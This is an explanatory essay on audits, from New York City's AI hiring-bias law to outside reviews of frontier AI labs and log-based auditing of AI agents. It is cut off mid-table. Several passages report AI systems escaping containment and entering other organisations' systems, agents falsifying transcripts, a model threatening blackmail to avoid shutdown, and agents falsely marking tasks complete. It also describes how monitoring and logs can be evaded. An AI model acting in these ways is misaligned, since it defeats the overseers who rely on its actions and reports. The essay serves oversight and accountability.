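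Local Law 144 does not require auditors to examine discrimination by age or disability, so even a flawless audit could miss either. The plaintiff in Mobley v. Workday alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against older applicants, and in May 2025 a federal court conditionally allowed a collective action. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* describes Mobley as the leading case on how far liability for hiring decisions extends.

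### Why silence is not proof of a violation

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The researchers sampled from a pool that included companies they already knew had published audits, so the rate among ordinary employers may well be lower.

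However, these figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may use it in a way the law does not cover, or may be breaking the law, perhaps by withholding an unfavourable audit. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". It resembles the "undecidable" verdict that Zhao proposed for claims with missing records, but here it applies to most of the employers studied.

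The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. This may be partly because employers chose which audits to publish. Several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the results, and one employer removed an audit that had shown low ratios. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that this is common, but employers have a motive to withhold unfavorable audits. The fines for one continuing violation come to at most about $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination claim.

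### Missing and invented data

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 people working under the law, in which auditors described difficulty getting data. The law binds employers, but the software supplier often holds the records. Some suppliers were reluctant to release them, and confidentiality agreements also hindered access. One auditor reported having to be aggressive with a supplier to get the data.

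Clients also resisted bad news. The same auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data. Other clients insisted that they could not be biased because they did not record race or sex. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the population is. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. The city gives so little guidance on choosing data that, according to one auditor, a dishonest firm could easily pick records that "would give stellar results". But some clients who had at first shared little data gave full access once early results suggested a problem.

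Many auditors already had a relationship with the client, and some also sold it advice, so they had much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. A few employers had used another department of their own company as the "independent" auditor. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, and auditors stand to gain business from a stricter law. But several of the same weaknesses appear in the audits themselves.

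Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, which found nine low ratios out of 386, because a full audit contains 23 ratios and counts toward the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The auditor must report how many such applicants there were but leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose the tool in the earlier example, which selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, had also assessed 100 people of unknown sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 20% and their impact ratio 0.4 instead of 0.8. Using such extreme assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the applicants with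 unknown data had the same demographic mix as the others. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

About one audit report in six used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. The city permits this when there are too few real records, and it sets no standards for the test data. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. These audits could not detect bias in the tool, because the scores had nothing to do with it.

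### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and the city's one was among them, the city's review caught at most about 6% of the violations. The department had an enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither for these reviews.

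Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. Even a careful review would therefore have missed the employers most likely to be hiding something, which is another case of the completeness problem.

The department relied on complaints to find everyone else, and the complaint system worked poorly. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department also asks people to name the tool they are complaining about, but an applicant who never received the required notice may not know that a tool was used. The department had not looked into why it received so few complaints.

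The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, train its staff and review audits more thoroughly. It cited limited resources in declining to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

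The public record showed little change by late summer 2026. In August the department's web page on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still offered its 2023 guidance and a general complaint link, and listed no new rule or central collection of audits. The department may have improved its internal procedures, which the page would not show. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which requires a study and public report on how such tools affect employees.

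State law has changed more. In December 2025, New York State expressly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, even without intent to discriminate, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. This gives employers more reason both to fix a biased tool and to avoid publishing an audit that reveals the bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

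### Ritual or bad law?

Some of these audits, such as those that tested random numbers, are rituals. The employer can post the result and carry on hiring as before, which is an example of what Power calls decoupling.

On the whole, though, the evidence fits better with a law that officials drafted too narrowly and barely enforced. More than half of the published audits contained at least one low ratio, which would be surprising if auditing AI for bias could only reassure people. The Comptroller's staff also found many problems at companies the city had already reviewed, so at least some of the faults were detectable. And much of the trouble comes from particular choices, such as letting employers decide whether the law covers them, setting no standards for test data and waiting for complaints.

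A defender of the ritual view could reply that these choices were no accident. Groves and colleagues found that software suppliers had lobbied for narrower definitions, and that civil society groups had warned that the words "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves, but the words stayed. If lobbying usually weakens such laws, well-designed bias audits may be possible but rare.

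Even without enforcement, the law led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether applicants benefited depends on how biased the recruiters who took over were, which the law does not require anyone to measure.

An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could build hiring tools with known biases and randomly assign auditors to work either under the present rules or with complete records, a fixed fee and no pressure to please a client. If the second group found far more of the biases, the present rules would be the main problem. If both groups missed most of them, the problem would be the auditors' methods, and better enforcement would help little. The city could also require a random sample of employers that have posted no audit to show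 which tools they use and how much weight they give them, which would reveal how many are breaking the law. Researchers could also follow employers after an audit found bias, to see whether they changed the tool and whether the gap in selection rates narrowed. If employers changed nothing even when auditors reliably found bias, the audits would be of little use to applicants.

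## Outside audits of the leading AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to hire outside auditors, but nobody has settled what those auditors should test, how much they should see or what they should publish. New York City, by contrast, told the auditors of hiring software which ratios to calculate. A few outsiders have already reviewed the AI companies, and their reviews give some idea of what an audit could find.

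### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed tests in which models went outside the environments meant to contain them. In four cases, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

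Each company committed to four layers of checking:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
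4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The arrangement resembles the one under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but without the legal force or inspectors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, as National Law Review points out. David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

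The first deadlines were set on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of the dates is also odd, because the deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for setting the standards.

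The accord does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what qualifications or access the auditor needs, which methods to use, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company could apparently comply by having a consultant test one model for a week and report privately to the board.

Auditors must judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. A filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests passes if it stops half, so the audit provides verification without validation. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who said that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

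### Auditing a company and not only its models

Brundage and colleagues had proposed answers to most of these questions in January 2026. They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about everything else the company runs. A developer usually has many versions of its models in use at once, including unreleased ones and ones with different safeguards for particular customers. Suppose it has 20 versions and someone has switched off a safety filter on one. An auditor who tests three versions at random has a 15% chance of including the faulty one, and an auditor who tests only the best-known public version may have no chance.

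Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, as they were in the Nimrod. A model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may still do something dangerous once engineers connect it to tools and give it a long task. Or a company may protect its public service well but guard the model itself poorly, so that a thief can copy it and run it without safeguards. Auditors therefore need to examine the company's computing hardware, partly to find undisclosed training runs, as well as who makes its safety decisions and under what pressure.

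Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. Access is cumulative, and the last column gives their view in January 2026:

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Testing from outside, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Possible now, with early pilots complete |
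| 2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals; training and testing logs; past incidents; interviews with staff | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible, possibly early 2027 |
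| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections of buildings at short notice; several separate audit teams | Very little, beyond the absence of completely new ways to cheat | Not yet feasible, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues regarded level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and wanted the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. They estimated, very loosely, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

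A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit should reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. It would probably miss abilities that take skill to elicit, and it could not be expected to detect deliberate concealment. A level is therefore more informative than a bare pass, because the reader learns which kinds of fault the auditor had no real chance of finding. But it does not measure an audit's power to detect faults, and two audits at the same level could differ greatly in how much they find.

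Under the proposal, an audit certificate would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when they changed. Auditors would examine slow-changing things like governance once or twice a year, review major releases as they happened, and use automatic monitoring for the rest. Robinson says the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". If so, an audit that takes months may describe a model the company has already replaced, which is another reason to examine how the company makes its decisions.

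Finally, Brundage and colleagues want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. They suggest it might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would be closer to the re-measurements in Gujarat than to the PCAOB's inspections.

They also want auditors not to depend on money from the companies they audit. They called for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, when the companies that signed the accord are supposed to have hired auditors of their own choosing.

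### What outside reviewers have found so far

Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. At the end of 2025, though, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and companies sometimes did not name them.

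The best-documented reviews are by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that an AI system might deliberately undermine the people using it. METR (2025) saw unredacted drafts and obtained further confidential evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and thought the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. The exchange led to several revisions of both the report and the review.

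Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits, but METR distinguished it from an assessment in which the reviewer builds a separate case for or against safety. A reviewer who starts from the company's argument can find errors in it but may miss a danger the company left out.

For its review of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also read a draft of Anthropic's own internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It judged the redactions by their scope, their stated reasons, how they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they were material. This is a sensible way to handle secrets, since readers who cannot see a passage still learn what an outsider thought of its removal. A further review covered the risks of AI systems automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*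 (2026) takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, along lines they had already discussed.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see confidential evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assessed whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. METR expected "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without the company's permission, to become substantially more robust within months. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

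In September 2026 Anthropic brought METR in for eight weeks to investigate the four incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that letter, according to Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. An outside investigation is particularly useful in such a dispute because the company has an obvious reason to prefer misconfiguration as the explanation.

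The next month, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. The METR employees may publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of the models' design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In October METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

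METR's clearest disagreement with a company came in a separate study of Anthropic's pace of development. METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change. It concluded that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

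Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to trust METR about some of the evidence, as it previously had to trust Anthropic.

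This study is the best evidence so far that deeper access makes a difference. A reader of the August report alone could hardly have known that it understated the acceleration. But the study is a single case about the speed of research, so it reveals little about how well METR would detect a dangerous model or a failed safeguard. Anthropic also does not have to invite a review. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern the company could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

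### What the law requires

The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its four layers into law. Existing laws mostly require companies to have safety policies and disclose them:

| Rule or proposal | Status | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The act is binding; companies choose whether to sign the code | Signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions; the European Commission can evaluate models itself |
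| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor that the company chooses |
| Dario Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | No legal force | Compulsory outside testing, with evaluators inside the companies |

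The European rules come closest to requiring outside audits. A developer that signs the code can still skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. A developer may also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the act's rules for general-purpose models.

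California and New York require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York gives them 72 hours to report, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. An auditor could use the frameworks and reports as evidence, but the laws don't require companies to hire one. According to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the state laws also leave out risks such as emotional dependence on AI, which the European code partly covers. Because few legal standards specify what a safety policy must achieve, an auditor may have little to check a company against except its own promises.

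Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that Congress require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is about as long as METR's 11-week study, so reviewers might have time to finish before their findings went out of date.

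Such a law could also weaken the existing rules. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked earlier would have overridden so much state law that thezvi did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Trump has also tried to use an executive order to block state regulation of AI, so the laws in California and New York may face challenges even if Congress does nothing.

### Arguments against outside audits

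David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until May 2026 and still co-chairs his council on science and technology, has attacked both the science behind AI testing and the idea of making it compulsory. In 2025 he said that AI evaluations rested on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". He was responding to a UK AI Security Institute report on "scheming" tests, which check whether AI systems secretly do things their developers do not want. The institute had found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*.

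The criticism of the tests is largely fair. In Anthropic's best-known example, a model threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had set out to produce this behaviour and had tried repeatedly. The result showed that the behaviour was possible, but did not measure how often it would occur. Poor tests are a reason to improve audits rather than abandon them. José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who told Transformer that AI evaluation was "in disarray", also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Much of an audit does not depend on these tests. For example, auditors can often use records and interviews to establish whether a company kept its monitoring switched on during a training run.

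Sacks also thinks developers should make their products safe without government intervention. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This puts the responsibility in the right place, but it gives outsiders no way to know whether a company's claim to be in control is true.

His main complaint is that compulsory testing would lead to regulatory capture, where an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. In August 2026 he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win. The quotation appears in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side. Delay is a real objection to making every model pass a test before release, but a weaker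 one to reviewers who already work inside the company, since they can start long before a model is ready. A $1 million audit would also be a much greater burden for a start-up than for Google, so a law that applied to small developers could well protect the largest ones. Requiring audits only of the most advanced companies would avoid most of this problem.

Capture can also work in the other direction, when companies gain influence over their auditors. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, which removes the most obvious pressure. But it depends on companies for access, and they give it free use of their models. A reviewer who expects to need that access again has some reason to soften its criticism.

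In The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), Zach Laidlaw accuses METR of ideological bias. He cites its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its origins in an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. These connections do not show that any of METR's findings are wrong. METR's November study contradicted Anthropic's public report, which is evidence against favouritism but not against a shared outlook. People who worry a great deal about AI might be inclined to find that it is advancing alarmingly fast. A second team with different views could examine the same data, and the charge of bias would be much weaker if it reached the same conclusions.

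A second team may be hard to find, because many of the people who understand these systems well enough to audit them own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar such people from leading an audit but let them help if they disclose their holdings, and they suggest training academics to enlarge the pool. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that even METR's employee-level access is not enough, because "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR's earlier work suggests that six people could still investigate a few questions thoroughly, but this would not be a clean report on the whole company.

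Because the accord is vague, its audits could also become a formality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, and exclude the main risks from the audit. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from the accreditation and minimum qualifications she recommends. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and Krell's employer is in the security business. Their remedies therefore need close examination, but the gaps they describe are clear from the accord itself.

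Even a rigorous audit may change nothing if the company can ignore the findings. Under the accord, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems its auditors identify, but the accord does not require the company to delay a release until they are fixed. To make the audit a real check, the committee could decide before the audit starts which findings would stop a release, and publish the list.

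## Checking what an AI agent did from its records

METR's staff can watch some of Anthropic's work as it happens. But most people who need to know what an AI agent did, such as a customer, a court or the firm that deployed it, have only the agent's records to examine afterwards. How much they can learn depends largely on who wrote those records.

### Why agents are harder to audit than ordinary software

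A payroll program follows the same steps every month, so an auditor who has tested those steps knows roughly what it did. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, points out that it can return a correct and harmless answer after opening files it had no permission to use. An auditor who checks only the answers will miss the unauthorized access.

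An agent's behaviour can also change when its owner has changed nothing, because a supplier updates the model, a tool starts returning different data or a permission expires. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that staff without engineering training built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked who would be alerted if it stopped working correctly, nobody could answer. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes replacing occasional audits of documents with continuous automatic checks.

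An agent may also pass a task to another agent, which picks a third-party tool that calls an outside service, and the log may record only the last call. The missing links are hard to infer from timing. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real sessions of coding agents and found 24 pairs in which one session had used another's work. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of these pairs, because the typical gap was more than a week.

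The most serious difficulty is that the system under audit usually writes its own log. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 harness frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record. Agents may also tamper with records. After AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

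Even an honest agent's account may be wrong about whether the work is finished. In Khan and Kumar's sessions, agents marked 322 tasks as complete after editing code, and in 58% of those cases no test or other check was run between the edit and marking the task complete.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five things an auditor must be able to establish before reaching a defensible verdict on an agent's action:

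| What the auditor must establish | Example of a record that falls short |
|---|---|
| What happened | The log shows a database query, but not what the agent asked for or received |
| In what context | The log shows an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of it |
| Whether the action met the policy | The policy requires approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
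| Who was responsible | The log names the agent that called a service, but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Whether the record can be trusted | Someone could have edited the log without leaving a trace |

One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains. So before a firm designs the log, it needs to decide which rules it will have to prove it followed.

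Nian and colleagues support their claim that agents fall short of these conditions with an automatic scan of the code of six open-source agent projects. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They acknowledge that the scan doesn't measure auditability, but argue that software without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the number of such weaknesses in a project doesn't show whether it keeps full logs. The scanner put only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence tier, and at least two of the projects are research tools that few firms would deploy.

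Tests of Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, suggest that keeping better records need not slow an agent much. Aegis checks each request against a policy, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive requests, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. The delay is therefore a poor reason not to keep records, although the figure comes from one program and excludes the time a person takes to approve a request.

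An agent may also have a route to its tools that bypasses Aegis, so Aegis's speed is not evidence that it monitors everything the agent does. In a separate test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. Blocking all 48 is consistent with missing up to about 6% of similar attacks, and perhaps many more of those designed to evade it. Aegis records which agent made a request but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

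When a record is missing, investigators can recover only part of it. One method hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part. In a test with every agent's name removed, it identified the right agent less than a quarter of the time. The alternatives did much worse, but even this method is too inaccurate to be a basis for assigning blame.

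### Testing one claim against three logs

Zhao works through an invented case that shows what good records make possible. A firm uses an agent to summarise the documents in a legal matter and email them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make this auditable, the auditor and the firm first fix its terms:

- **Policy.** Under version 3 of policy P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm. A grant is a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server, and it must name the recipient and the exact file.
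- **Actions and period.** The claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address between 1 and 31 March 2026.
- **Records.** The auditor will use the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through. Different teams run the server and the gateway, and the agent controls neither.
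- **Decision rule.** One proven violation contradicts the claim. The auditor can call it supported only after matching every email in a complete gateway log to a valid grant. Otherwise it is undecidable.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential paragraph into a message without breaking P-7. It also allows a person to approve a batch of documents at once. Anyone told that the claim was supported therefore needs to see its full wording.

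Zhao then varies the evidence:

| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step, but the auditor has no record of any email | The claim is undecidable, because settings show only what the agent could do |
| The agent's log names a grant. The server's log shows that a person approved it at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient at 10:02:15 | This email met the policy |
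| The agent's log shows that the user confirmed an email in the chat window. The gateway delivered it, but the server's log, which is complete, contains no grant for it | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
| The agent's log passes every test for tampering and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four | The fourth email is undecidable |

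The confirmation in the chat window does not count as authorisation because the agent's own software recorded it and did not tie it to a grant. The window might have shown the user one document while the agent attached another. The grant is better evidence because a system outside the agent's control recorded that a person had approved sending this file to this recipient. A draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

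The firm cannot tell whether the agent sent the fourth email, because the gateway identifies only the account that sent it. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm could settle such cases in future by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

Zhao is right that a lost log does not prove a violation, and recommends reporting the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping. But if a verdict of "undecidable" carries no penalty, a firm with something to hide has a reason to lose the log, much as New York employers had a reason not to publish their bias audits. A regulator or customer could remove that incentive by penalising firms for missing records. The method is also untested, because Zhao used made-up records and ran no agent.

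### Hash chains, signatures and public logs

Engineers usually protect a log with a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the data produces a completely different string. Each entry in the log carries a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

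If someone alters entry 50, the hashes for that entry and every entry after it no longer match. The log's keeper may also sign the entries digitally, which shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved them.

However, a keeper who holds the key can alter entry 50, recalculate every later hash and sign the result. To prevent this, someone else must hold a copy of an earlier hash, known as a checkpoint. The strongest version is a public log, which anyone can copy and compare.

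Public logs of this kind came into wide use in web security after a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that had passed its audits. DigiNotar issued the certificates that browsers rely on to confirm that a website really belongs to, for example, a bank. In 2011 an intruder created more than 500 false certificates on its systems, including one for Google's sites that someone used to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that July but did not make it public, and the false Google certificate came to light only in late August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Investigators found that DigiNotar kept most of its logs on the servers the intruder had controlled and that someone had tampered with them, so the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

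Google engineers responded by developing Certificate Transparency, which became an experimental internet standard in 2013. It works as follows:

1. The issuer sends each new certificate to several public logs, run by different organisations.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without enough of these promises. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018.
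4. Website owners search the logs for certificates that they did not request.

The hashes in each log form a tree, in which each hash combines the two below it. The log's operator can prove that it contains a particular certificate by supplying only the hashes along one path through the tree, about 20 for a log of a million certificates. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

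The system has caught errors. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created an unauthorised certificate for google.com. But the system depends on people reading the logs. Starting in February 2024, a Croatian issuer, Fina, created 12 unauthorised certificates for an internet service run by Cloudflare, and Cloudflare did not notice until September 2025.

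Certificate Transparency also deals with missing entries, because most browsers reject a certificate that its issuer keeps out of the logs. Most proposals for agents copy the hashes but not this enforcement. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, combines hash chains with checkpoints on a public blockchain, but explicitly does not aim to ensure that every event reaches the recorder. A firm could come closer to the browsers' enforcement by having its mail gateway reject any email that the agent sends without a grant and a receipt from an outside log.

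Zhao gives a short proof that sealing the agent's own log cannot fill this gap. The proof compares two versions of March. The agent sends two approved emails in both, but in the second version it also sends an unapproved third email and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, with the same valid hashes and signatures, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the auditor can only answer "undecidable". Auditors call this the completeness problem, and the only solution is evidence from outside the log.

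### A second record kept outside the agent

Dai and colleagues tested how much such evidence helps. First they added a hash chain to one harness's log and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

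They then kept a separate ledger that the harness could not alter. One part recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other recorded every program the agent started and every file it changed. A simple program compared the ledger with the harness's log. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log had been invented or altered. The comparison caught all 28 false records.

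For a harder test, Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of a set of ordinary records, and fixed the rules of comparison before those records existed:

| Method | Altered records detected | Sound records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
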